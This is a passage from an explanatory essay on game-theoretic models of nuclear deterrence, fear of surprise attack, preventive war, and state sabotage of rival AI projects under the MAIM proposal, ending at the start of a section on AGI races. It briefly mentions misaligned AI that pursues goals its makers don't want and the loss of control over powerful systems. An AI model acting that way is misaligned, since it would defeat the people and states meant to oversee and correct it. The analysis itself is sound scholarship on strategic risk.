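|
|-- A attacks, B waits
|      |-- B yields .......................... A wins     (4, 1)
|      |-- B retaliates ...................... War        (2, 2)
|
|-- B attacks, A waits
       |-- A yields .......................... B wins     (1, 4)
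       |-- A retaliates ...................... War        (2, 2)
```

A strategy now specifies what a state does at the start and what it does if it has waited and the other has attacked. A state that attacks at the start never reaches the second decision, but its strategy must still include one, so attacking appears twice in the table.

| | B waits, would yield | B waits, would retaliate | B attacks, would have yielded | B attacks, would have retaliated |
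|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A waits, would yield** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| **A waits, would retaliate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 ** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **A attacks, would have yielded** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 * | 2, 2 * |
| **A attacks, would have retaliated** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 * | 2, 2 ** |

The game has five Nash equilibria. In four of them, both states attack at the start. In the fifth, both wait and would retaliate if attacked. Neither can gain by attacking in that case, because an attack would lead to war and reduce its payoff from 3 to 2.

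Three of the war equilibria are not subgame perfect. In each of them, at least one state plans to yield if it waits and the other attacks, even though it would get 1 by yielding and 2 by retaliating. The two subgame perfect equilibria are immediate war between states that would always fight and peace between states that would retaliate.

Both states prefer the peace, and Zagare says that this gives them a very good reason to choose it. The numbers give them another. If both are sure to retaliate, any attack means war and 2 for each. A state that waits gets 3 if the other waits and 2 if the other attacks, so it never does worse than by attacking and sometimes does better. (This assumes that a war is worth the same to a state whether it strikes first or second. Without that assumption, the fear of a surprise attack can give a state a reason to strike.)

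So one extra move makes peace a rational outcome, even for players whose first choice is to win by attacking alone. This answers Field's claim that rational, self-regarding players with these payoffs must attack. Zagare points out that it also undermines Field's use of the laboratory results. If the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model of the Cold War, experiments on how people play it don't explain why the superpowers held back.

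But the result depends on the payoffs. Suppose the tree stays the same but both states have the payoffs of chicken, where losing is worth 2 and war is worth 1. The plan to wait and retaliate is still a Nash equilibrium when both states adopt it, because neither would attack if it believed the other's threat. But it is no longer subgame perfect, because a state that had just been attacked would get more by yielding. The threat to retaliate is therefore not credible, and a state that knows this can attack and get 4.

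Schelling modelled nuclear confrontations as chicken, so he had to argue that leaders could deter an attack by seeming irrational enough to retaliate. Zagare complains that Schelling's leaders are rational when threatened but irrational when threatening others, and a theorist who can switch between the two assumptions can explain any outcome.

Much therefore depends on whether a country that has already lost cities would prefer to retaliate. It might have selfish reasons to do so if the enemy had more missiles to fire or an army on the way, since retaliation could limit further losses. Field's submarine commander has no such reason. Zagare adopts the payoffs that Field attributed to von Neumann, so he doesn't try to settle the question with evidence. That is fair in a reply to Field, but anyone using the same model to explain the Cold War would have to show that leaders ranked the outcomes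 that way.

### When a strike might disarm the victim

A country may also want to retaliate but be unable to. Field's argument assumed that a strike might destroy the enemy's weapons or its will to fight. Zagare concedes that the game above excludes this possibility. In that game, the victim can always retaliate, and with the payoffs given, it always does.

Suppose that the payoffs are measured values, the other side is waiting, and it retaliates against an attack with probability r. Attacking then yields 2r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 2r on average, while waiting yields 3 if the peace holds. Attacking is therefore better only if r is below ½.

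If war is far worse, at −100, and losing is worse still, so that the victim still prefers to retaliate, then attacking yields 4 − 104r, where r is the chance of retaliation. That is more than the 3 from waiting only if r is below 1 in 104. The attacker would need to be more than 99 percent sure of escaping retaliation, so "some possibility" of disarming the enemy is not nearly enough. Von Neumann would have valued waiting at less than 3, because he thought war was coming anyway.

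Zagare handles the problem by making each state unsure of the other's preferences. He argues that, to a state thinking of attacking, a rival that can't retaliate effectively is equivalent to one that chooses not to. He and Kilgour analysed this version in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000). An equilibrium in such a game specifies what each possible type of player would do and how players revise their beliefs about each other as they see more moves. Zagare and Kilgour found three equilibria in which it is rational to wait at first and the status quo can survive. In one of these, the "sure-thing" deterrence equilibrium, the status quo always survives, even if neither state would retaliate.

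Doubts about retaliation therefore don't necessarily make attack the only rational choice. But two governments may not reach a peaceful equilibrium even if one exists. Zagare writes that showing mutual deterrence can be rational is different from showing that it is robust or almost certain, and he has argued elsewhere that it is fragile.

He also takes the attacker's point of view when he treats inability and unwillingness to retaliate as equivalent. The two are very different for the victim. A state that has decided never to retaliate loses nothing more if its missiles are destroyed, while one that depends on them may feel it has to use them early.

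In 1961, the chance of disarming the Soviet Union may have looked unusually good. Satellite photographs had shown that the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, and in September American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four in operation. During the Berlin crisis that year, Carl Kaysen, an adviser to President Kennedy, drew up a plan for a first strike. According to Field, he estimated that only five to thirteen million Americans might die. Kaysen also warned that a few powerful weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. The administration rejected the plan.

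Field takes this as a sign that something other than self-interest held American leaders back, but it is weak evidence, because leaders who cared only about their own country had an obvious reason to reject a plan that might kill thirteen million of its people. Eisenhower had doubted that even winning would be worth it. He expected that a victorious United States would be too damaged to have representative government for at least twenty years. A president who expects this ranks attacking alone (T) below peace (R), and so isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

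The years before the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, are a better test of Field's view. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, so fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain why the United States didn't attack. Zagare sets out to explain only the 1950s and early 1960s. But American leaders may have held back because they thought the losses in even a one-sided war would outweigh the gains, or because they had no wish to start one. Zagare allows for something similar later in the Cold War. He calls it an open empirical question whether both superpowers were deterring each other, only one needed deterring, or deterrence had nothing to do with the peace.

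## Missing options: fear of surprise attack and the choice to hold back

Two governments can both prefer peace to any war, even one they would win, and still be tempted to attack because each fears the other is about to. In Schelling's example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each step in this reasoning seems to give the burglar another reason to shoot first.

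In the RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear could build up like this between two rational players. He answered that it depends on what the players can do about their fear. He included a version of the paper in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, reissued as Schelling (1980).

### How far does the chain of fear run?

Schelling rejected a method that estimates the risk of attack in steps, because nothing in it generates the numbers for the later steps and each one is a separate guess. The method starts with a 10 percent chance that the other side simply wants to attack. It then adds a 10 percent chance that the other side thinks you want to attack, another 10 percent chance that it thinks you think it wants to, and so on. By this method, the chance of an attack is 65 percent after ten steps, and war is certain if the chain never ends.

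Schelling built a game in which peace is worth 1 to each player, a war in which both strike at once is worth 0, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, and suffering one is worth −0.5. These are stag hunt payoffs, since peace is the best outcome for both. He then supposed that each player has some chance, a, of attacking even when it should hold back, perhaps because it is irrational, it launches by accident, or the analyst has misjudged what it wants. Both players know these chances.

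Suppose the other side means to hold back but attacks anyway with probability a. If you strike, you get 0.5 if it holds back and 0 if it attacks, for an average of 0.5(1 − a). If you hold back, you get 1 if it does the same and −0.5 if it attacks, for an average of 1 − 1.5a. Holding back is better as long as a is below 0.5. More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth h and suffering one is worth −h, holding back is better as long as a is below 1 − h.

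The players' reasoning about each other's fears either adds nothing to the risk of attack or makes war certain. If a is 0.2 for both players, each does better by holding back and can see that the same is true of the other, so neither has anything to fear beyond the original 20 percent chance of attack. If a is 0.8 for one player only, the steadier player attacks in self-defence. The erratic player would still prefer mutual restraint, but it can see the attack coming, so it attacks too.

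A long crisis can push the risk of attack over the limit. Suppose the players take turns and one of them has a 5 percent chance of an irrational attack on each turn. Over 14 turns, the chance of at least one such attack is 51 percent, so the other player would do better to attack at the start.

The limit also depends on how bad war is. Suppose peace is worth 0, striking first −60, striking at the same time −80 and being struck first −100. Attacking a rival that would have held back is 60 worse than holding back, while holding back against a rival that attacks is 20 worse than attacking. Striking is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 60/(60 + 20), or 75 percent. A mild suspicion therefore doesn't justify striking, even though going first is much better than going second.

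Schelling got this reassuring result partly by assuming that players will choose mutual restraint whenever it is the best outcome for both, even though mutual attack is also an equilibrium of a stag hunt. He admitted that this assumption was questionable if peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. He also assumed that both players know the value of *a*, which real governments can only guess.

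### When fear does build up

The burglar and the householder are in more danger if they shoot out of nervousness. Each one's visible nervousness makes the other more nervous and more likely to fire. Neither is choosing the best action, so neither can work out that the other has no reason to shoot.

Schelling found that rational governments could end up in the same spiral if they relied on imperfect warning systems. Operators may mistake attacking planes for seagulls, or the reverse. If they demand less evidence before responding, they will miss fewer real attacks but start more wars by mistake. A government that becomes more afraid of its rival therefore has good reason to lower its standard of evidence. This puts the rival in more danger, so the rival lowers its standard too.

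Suppose two sides, A and B, each respond to every extra percentage point of danger from the other by accepting an extra half-point risk of attacking by mistake. If something raises A's risk by 1 point, B's rises by 0.5, A's by another 0.25, and so on. The total increases level off at about 1.33 points for A and 0.67 for B. If each side responds point for point, the risks keep climbing.

Even where the process settles, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma over how to set their alarms. Both would be better off if they both demanded more evidence, but neither wants to do so alone. In one version of the model, the two sides must have identical warning systems and are equally likely to attack deliberately. Schelling calculated that they would then be better off with no warning systems, provided a successful surprise attack was still worth less than peace.

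### Backing down

In Schelling's basic game, a player can only attack or hold back. A government in a crisis may also be able to give up what it is fighting over.

*Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) reconsidered the usual argument for pre-emption. According to that argument, even a successful first strike can't protect the attacker from terrible retaliation, but striking may look like the least bad option if going first is better than going second and war seems likely enough. Powell found four general conditions that together make a crisis completely stable even though striking first has an advantage. He concluded that analysts focus too narrowly on that advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors.

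Whether a first strike is the least bad option depends on what else the government can do. In a simple crisis with the war payoffs used above, A moves first and can strike or stand firm. If A stands firm, B has the same choice. A standoff that neither side ends is worth −70 to each, because it will very probably lead to war. Now suppose one or both sides can also back down. A side that backs down loses 10, and the other gains 10.

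| Who can back down? | What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A strikes | −60 | −100 |
| Only A | A backs down | −10 | 10 |
| Only B | A stands firm, B backs down | 10 | −10 |
| Both | A stands firm, B backs down | 10 | −10 |

When neither side can back down, B will strike if A stands firm, because B prefers −60 to −70. A would then get −100, so it strikes first. An analyst who left out the option to back down would give a valid proof that A should start a nuclear war. Giving either side that option is enough to prevent this, even though going first in a war is still worth 40 more than going second.

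Backing down works here because it is better for A than even a successful first strike, and because B has no reason to attack a rival that has just given it what it wanted. If B would attack anyway, or if A expected surrender to be as bad as nuclear war, the first row would apply again. More nuclear powers also make stability harder to guarantee. With M powers, a crisis is sure to be stable if each would strike only when it was more than (M − 1)/M certain that war was otherwise inevitable. For three powers, this threshold is two-thirds.

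Each side may hope that the other will back down. They can then escalate gradually, which Schelling compared to rocking a boat. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to drown everyone unless the other person rows, but a passenger who rocks the boat creates a real risk that both want to end. Suppose that each week of standing firm carries a 1 percent chance of a war worth −80 points. The expected loss is 0.8 points a week, small compared with the 20 points between winning and losing the dispute. A government can therefore keep up the pressure without choosing between surrender and a first strike. After 25 weeks, though, the chance that war has broken out is 22 percent, and a model that includes only deliberate attacks would leave out this risk.

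### Waiting to check

A government warned of an attack may also be able to wait for better information. Suppose the warning is 80 percent likely to be right, and that the country would lose some of its weapons by waiting if the attack is real.

| Choice | Attack is real | False alarm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | −80 | −60 | −76 |
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | −80 |
| Wait and verify, then respond | −85 | 0 | −68 |

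If the model has only the first two rows, striking is the best choice, even though there is a one in five chance that nobody is attacking. Adding the third row changes which choice is best.

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant-colonel, was monitoring an early-warning system when it showed five American missiles. He decided it was a false alarm and didn't pass the warning on. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, note that he later described his decision as based on a guess. A warning may have to pass through several people before anyone launches a missile, and a model with a single player called "the Soviet Union" leaves out their chances to hold back.

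### How often does fear start a war?

Pre-emptive wars seem to be rare. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), looked for wars between states since 1816 that broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

Reiter's count is evidence against any model in which mutual suspicion and an advantage in striking first are enough to cause a war, since many rivals must have had both without fighting. But the count doesn't measure how many crises came close to war. It also includes the First World War, which shows that this kind of war can be catastrophic even though it is rare.

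Laboratory games can isolate fear by removing other reasons to attack. In an experiment by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), two participants each received 1,500 yen and could press a button within 60 seconds. If neither pressed it, both kept the money. If one pressed first, that person lost 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 and could no longer press. Almost half of the participants pressed the button. In another version, only one of the two had a working button and so had nothing to fear, and only one of 26 participants pressed it.

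*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), which reports these figures, repeated the two-button game with 176 students at Hokkaido University. This time players started with 1,000 yen, and the victim of an attack lost 500. The attack rate was 19.3 percent and did not depend on whether the two players belonged to the same group, but the groups were artificial, based on a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. *War or Peace* used the same kind of game with real nationalities and found a different result among 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. Chinese and Japanese participants attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots.

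The payoffs help explain why the attack rate fell in the Hokkaido experiment. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, a player who cares only about money should attack when the chance that the other will attack is above 18 percent in the original game, or above 33 percent in the Hokkaido game. Almost half attacked in the original experiment, so a frightened player was right to press the button. At Hokkaido, fewer than one in five attacked, and those who did lost money on average. *Preemptive Strikes* found that raising the risk of being attacked led to more pre-emptive strikes, an effect partly explained by a loss of hope in one of its studies.

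Players can also learn to trust each other if the game lasts longer. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players built up earnings over many rounds, and either could "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim lost everything earned so far, could earn little afterwards and couldn't strike back. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it. They also found that trust could considerably reduce hostility. According to Abbink and colleagues, fear led up to 80 percent of participants to strike.

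Abbink and colleagues then added weapons. Their 228 participants played in pairs for 13 rounds and could buy one "rocket" in each of the first 12. A player with more rockets than the other could strike safely, but if both had the same number, a strike destroyed both players. Striking cost money and earned none, so players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never have bought a rocket or attacked.

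| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both start equal and can see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Both start equal but can't see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

In the first version, in 17 pairs one player got ahead, and nine of those leaders struck immediately. Hiding the numbers made a strike much riskier, because an attacker who turned out to have no lead would be destroyed. Trade gave players something to lose by attacking, and strikes became much less common even though one side was always ahead.

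These results show that people who are afraid enough will pay to harm a stranger who has done nothing to them. They are weaker evidence about governments. The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and an attack in the button game brought no retaliation. The games also left out the choices that matter in Powell's argument: conceding something to the other player to end the danger, or waiting to find out whether an attack was coming.

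### When there really are only two options

Sometimes a real government, like the one in the model, can't wait or back down. In the warning example, waiting was worth −85 if the attack was real, because most of the country's weapons survived. If the weapons were so vulnerable that waiting was worth less than −95 in that case, striking immediately would have the best average payoff. A very short warning time could have the same effect by leaving no time to check. A model with two options would then describe the choice fairly.

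Vulnerable weapons can also make a rival more likely to believe a warning of attack. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* describes how a country might disperse its nuclear forces or switch on its wartime communications in a crisis to make them harder to destroy. Its rival could take this as a sign that a nuclear attack was imminent and strike first. Backing down can be dangerous too, and Schelling pointed out that governments may refuse to back down if doing so would leave them militarily vulnerable, even for a moment.

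Whether these options exist depends on the crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises differ in how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and in how well leaders can control escalation. An analyst who claims that a government must strike now should be able to say how long the government has to decide, how many of its weapons would survive an attack, and what its rival would do if it backed down.

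Even a correct two-option model may cover only the last few minutes of a crisis. Governments have more choices earlier, and Schelling thought some of these should make a government's own surprise attacks less effective. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 0.9 and each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally. Peace is unstable because 0.2 is above the limit of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If both sides protect their forces so that surprise works only half the time, an attack is worth 0.45 on average, the limit rises to 0.55, and neither side has a reason to strike.

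Schelling compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, a rich country might gain by paying for improvements to its enemy's warning system. An agreement to make the alarms less sensitive would be much harder to enforce, because neither side can see how much evidence the other will demand in an emergency.

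## Shifting power: preventive war and sabotage of AI projects

A government that expects its rival to grow stronger may be tempted to start a preventive war, but it isn't obvious why it would have to fight. War destroys things both sides want, so some division of what they are disputing should leave both better off than a war would. The rising state could offer such a division and promise to respect it after it has grown stronger.

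Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that nobody would believe a rising state's promise not to demand more later. No court or police force can hold a state to its word, and once the rising state is stronger, it will do better by demanding more. The declining state can foresee this, so it may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

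### A worked example

Suppose two states both claim a province that yields revenue of 1 this year and 1 next year. The winner of a war keeps the province from then on. One state is declining and would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.3 next year. A war costs each side 0.2.

If the declining state attacks now, it gets (0.7 × 2) − 0.2 = 1.2 on average. If it waits, it gets at most 1 this year, when the rising state hands over all the revenue. Next year the rising state will offer just enough to make fighting pointless, which is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, so the declining state attacks.

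The rising state gets only 0.4 from this war. It would have preferred to give up all of this year's revenue and 0.3 of next year's, which would have left it with 0.7 and the declining state with 1.3. But both states know that next year it would have no reason to hand over more than 0.1.

The two states agree about who would probably win, understand each other's aims, and both dislike war. Reassurance about motives, which could end an ordinary security dilemma, would therefore not help them. Fearon also points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, he writes, it would not then have invaded the United States, but it would have had considerable leverage over a country that relied on oil.

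### What the result depends on

Small changes to the example can reverse the declining state's choice.

| Change to the example | War now | Peace, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.1 | Attack |
| Its chance of winning next year is 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Wait |
| Its chance is equally likely to fall to 0.3 or stay at 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Wait |
| Next year, the two states split equally what they save by not fighting | 1.2 | 1.3 | Wait |
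| The revenue lasts a third year, and the declining state gets everything saved by not fighting | 1.9 | 1.8 | Attack |

The third row matters most for real decisions, because governments have to guess how power will shift. An attacker accepts the losses of war now to prevent a decline that might never happen. If the probability of the fall is f, peace is worth up to 1.5 − 0.4f, and war is better only if f is above 75 percent.

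The fourth row drops the assumption that the rising state makes all the demands. In the original example, as in Fearon's model, the rising state leaves the declining state with no more than it could get by fighting, which is the harshest peace the declining state would accept. If the two states bargain on more equal terms next year, the declining state no longer has a reason to go to war.

A longer future can restore the reason for preventive war. In the last row, the rising state could get (0.7 × 2) − 0.2 = 1.2 by fighting next year, so it won't accept less. This leaves at most 0.8 for its rival over the last two years. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalizes this limit. A rising state can't credibly promise to keep less than it could win by force. War follows if power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what would be left of the prize if each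 side first took what it could secure by fighting.

The way an analyst counts the costs of war matters too. Fearon's formal model has no last year, and war has a single cost, c. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

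As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so very patient states would go to war over a tiny shift in power. This happens because a one-time loss, however large, is negligible compared with an endless stream of revenue. Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize. Patient states then fight if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift has to be more than 0.25. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage, so a preventive one would make sense only if the alternative was even worse than losing the whole prize.

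Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union then invaded. Fearon showed in later work that such bargaining need not end in war if each small concession changes the military odds only slightly, but a concession that changes them abruptly can lead to war.

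Preventive motives rarely seem to cause a war by themselves. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it wasn't worth proposing. Yet the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and Fearon concludes that the fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. In these models, a rising state should also keep the peace because it will be stronger later, but *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) counts Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war.

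### Sabotage as a deterrent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human mental work, could cause a large shift in power. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could cause a larger one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state gets superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of commitment problems. The essay calls this war pre-emptive, but the motive it describes is largely preventive.

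In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states manage this danger through deterrence. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

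*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and tampering with AI models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might make states police themselves.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give two reasons why a state would carry out the threat. A rival's powerful AI system would endanger everyone's survival if the rival lost control of it, and the survival of other states if the rival kept control. For the second reason, the later peace might be far worse than the loss of revenue in the province example, so even a very costly attack could be rational.

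Sabotage might also harm the declining state much less than war would. In the example, the state's position next year is worth 0.5 if its chance of winning stays at 0.7, and 0.1 if it falls to 0.3. Preventing the fall is therefore worth 0.4, so sabotage that works half the time is worthwhile if the state's expected losses from it, including from any war it might start, are below 0.2. An analyst who models only war and acceptance misses this option.

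### Would power shift that far?

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would threaten the survival of a nuclear power. He argues in his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable or provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Nobody could test such a complicated strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Even a state with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

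If he is right, the survival argument for sabotage is much weaker, at least against a rival that stays in control of its AI. But under his own 1995 theory some motive would remain, because a declining state can fear bad terms in trade, technology and regional disputes without fearing an invasion. Since the leading state has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres over such terms would be very dangerous, so covert sabotage is the more plausible response.

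In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects power to shift too gradually for a preventive attack to make sense. He thinks superintelligence will emerge from a thousand small steps, reach some fields long before others, and often take years to produce practical advantages. If power does shift this gradually, Powell's condition supports Mazarr's conclusion, because under that condition war requires a large shift in a single period. But the forecast could be wrong, and Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change how both sides think.

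Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a state might attack because it believes its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if that is technically impossible. In the model, leaders act on the probability they believe, so a false belief that the fall is 90 percent likely leads to the same attack as a correct one.

The danger could also come through an existing dispute, much as German fears of decline did in 1914. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

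### When to strike

A state can deter a bid for AI dominance only if it can recognise one. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and the ability to sabotage them. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack.

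Besides causing mistaken attacks, poor intelligence can remove a state's reason to hold back. Suppose a state whose project survives gets 3 if it raced and 2 if it held back, and a state whose project is sabotaged gets 0. If rivals sabotage 60 percent of racing projects and leave restrained ones alone, racing is worth 1.2 on average and holding back is worth 2, so the state holds back. If rivals often confuse the two and also sabotage 45 percent of restrained projects, holding back is worth only 1.1 on average, so the state races even though the risk to racing projects is still 60 percent.

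Experts disagree about whether faster progress would make this problem better or worse. In the collection with Fearon's essay, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because competitors already cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, but a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its best project, and the collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely.

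### Credibility and escalation

Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but weaker against a covert operation to spoil one training run, which may need only one good opportunity.

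*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over a race but says that improved surveillance and security could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. States would then have only the threat of missile attack left, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. If the rival expects this, it has a reason to strike early, when it knows least about what it is attacking.

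His most fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which relied on each side's ability to retaliate. Under MAIM, each side tries to keep the peace by being ready to strike first. They would watch each other with near-paranoia, and he and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The threat of retaliation could in principle deter sabotage as well, but the victim has to know whom to punish. Mueller notes that a large missile attack would be obvious, whereas a cyberattack, an assassination or other sabotage might stay hidden. Covert attacks are therefore the hardest to deter, although they are also the least likely to start a war.

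Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later wrote a response to critics, but the original proposal already contains two answers to the charge that it invites war. The first is that states would bomb data centres only as a last resort. This lowers the risk of escalation only as long as milder methods work, so it doesn't answer the warning in *Against racing to AGI*. The second is that threatened states will attack dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone makes this a doctrine. If that is true, abandoning MAIM as a policy would not remove the danger.

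Mazarr's alternative begins with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. These commitments face Fearon's problem, because a state that thought it was about to fall far behind would have a strong reason to break them. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough and relies mainly on resilience, which involves dispersing, hiding and defending AI facilities and preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents.

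### Making decline less dangerous

In the province example, the declining state attacks because its chance of winning will fall to 0.3. If preparation kept the chance at 0.4, peace would be worth up to 1.2, the same as war, and a chance above 0.4 would remove the reason to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends similar preparation for the United States. It proposes making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

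The rising state can also help avoid war by giving away some of its new strength, and Fearon shows that it may even gain by doing so. In the example, if it raised its rival's chance of winning next year from 0.3 to just above 0.4, it would keep nearly 0.8 of next year's revenue in peace, against a total of 0.4 from a war now. European powers once followed a similar practice called compensation. A state that gained territory was expected to let other states gain too, which reduced their incentive to fight. Mueller's modern equivalent is to share technology or offer transparency so that a rival prefers the status quo to an attack.

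Hardening data centres has a less certain effect. It makes sabotage more difficult, so a rival that stood to lose little by coming second would give up the idea, but one that believed its survival was at stake might use missiles instead. Whether hardening makes the world safer therefore depends on how bad the rival expects second place to be.

### Root's models of mutual sabotage

Sabotage can also be an equilibrium in a model where power doesn't shift. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, models competition between the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other.

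The result depends on each country getting a higher payoff from sabotaging a cooperating rival than from cooperating with it (T above R). As with the nuclear arms race, evidence that Washington and Beijing fear each other's AI projects is not enough to show that they would prefer sabotage to mutual cooperation.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation easier.

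Root's last extension adds risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers don't want). These risks could create conditions for the countries to cooperate on stopping the spread of dangerous AI.

A calculation shows how this could work. Take the familiar payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, which are illustrative and not Root's. Suppose that any sabotage pushes AI projects into secrecy and that the added risk of disaster lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5. T falls to 2.5, P to 0.5 and S to −0.5, while R stays at 3. The game is now a stag hunt, so the two countries could cooperate if each had some reason to expect the other to hold back.

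The same kind of risk can have the opposite effect if it comes from the AI projects and sabotage stops those projects. Suppose each surviving project lowers both countries' payoffs by 0.75. If neither country sabotages the other, both projects survive and R falls to 1.5. If only one does, one project survives, so T is 3.25 and S is 0.25. If both do, neither project survives and P stays at 2. Both countries now prefer mutual sabotage to leaving each other alone, which makes the game deadlock.

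Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have something like this second case in mind when they list loss of control as a reason for sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is less confident that sabotage would work. It says a world of mutual threats would probably be safer than an international arms race, but that states could still build misaligned AI and cause a catastrophe. An analyst who adds a shared risk to the model therefore needs evidence on whether sabotage would make a disaster more or less likely.

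## Racing to build AGI: models of one race that disagree

The usual argument for racing to build AGI is that going faster is better for us whatever our rival does. *Against racing to AGI* presents this argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the dominant strategy for both sides, and then objects to it.

A rushed AGI might also cause a disaster that harms everyone, including a side that held back. Formal models that include this shared danger give different results about its effect. In one model, a large enough danger turns the race into a stag hunt, so both sides could slow down. In another, the size of the danger doesn't affect when a rational player deploys its AGI. The models' equations differ much less than their conclusions, and most of the disagreement comes from one payoff.

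### A danger that changes the game

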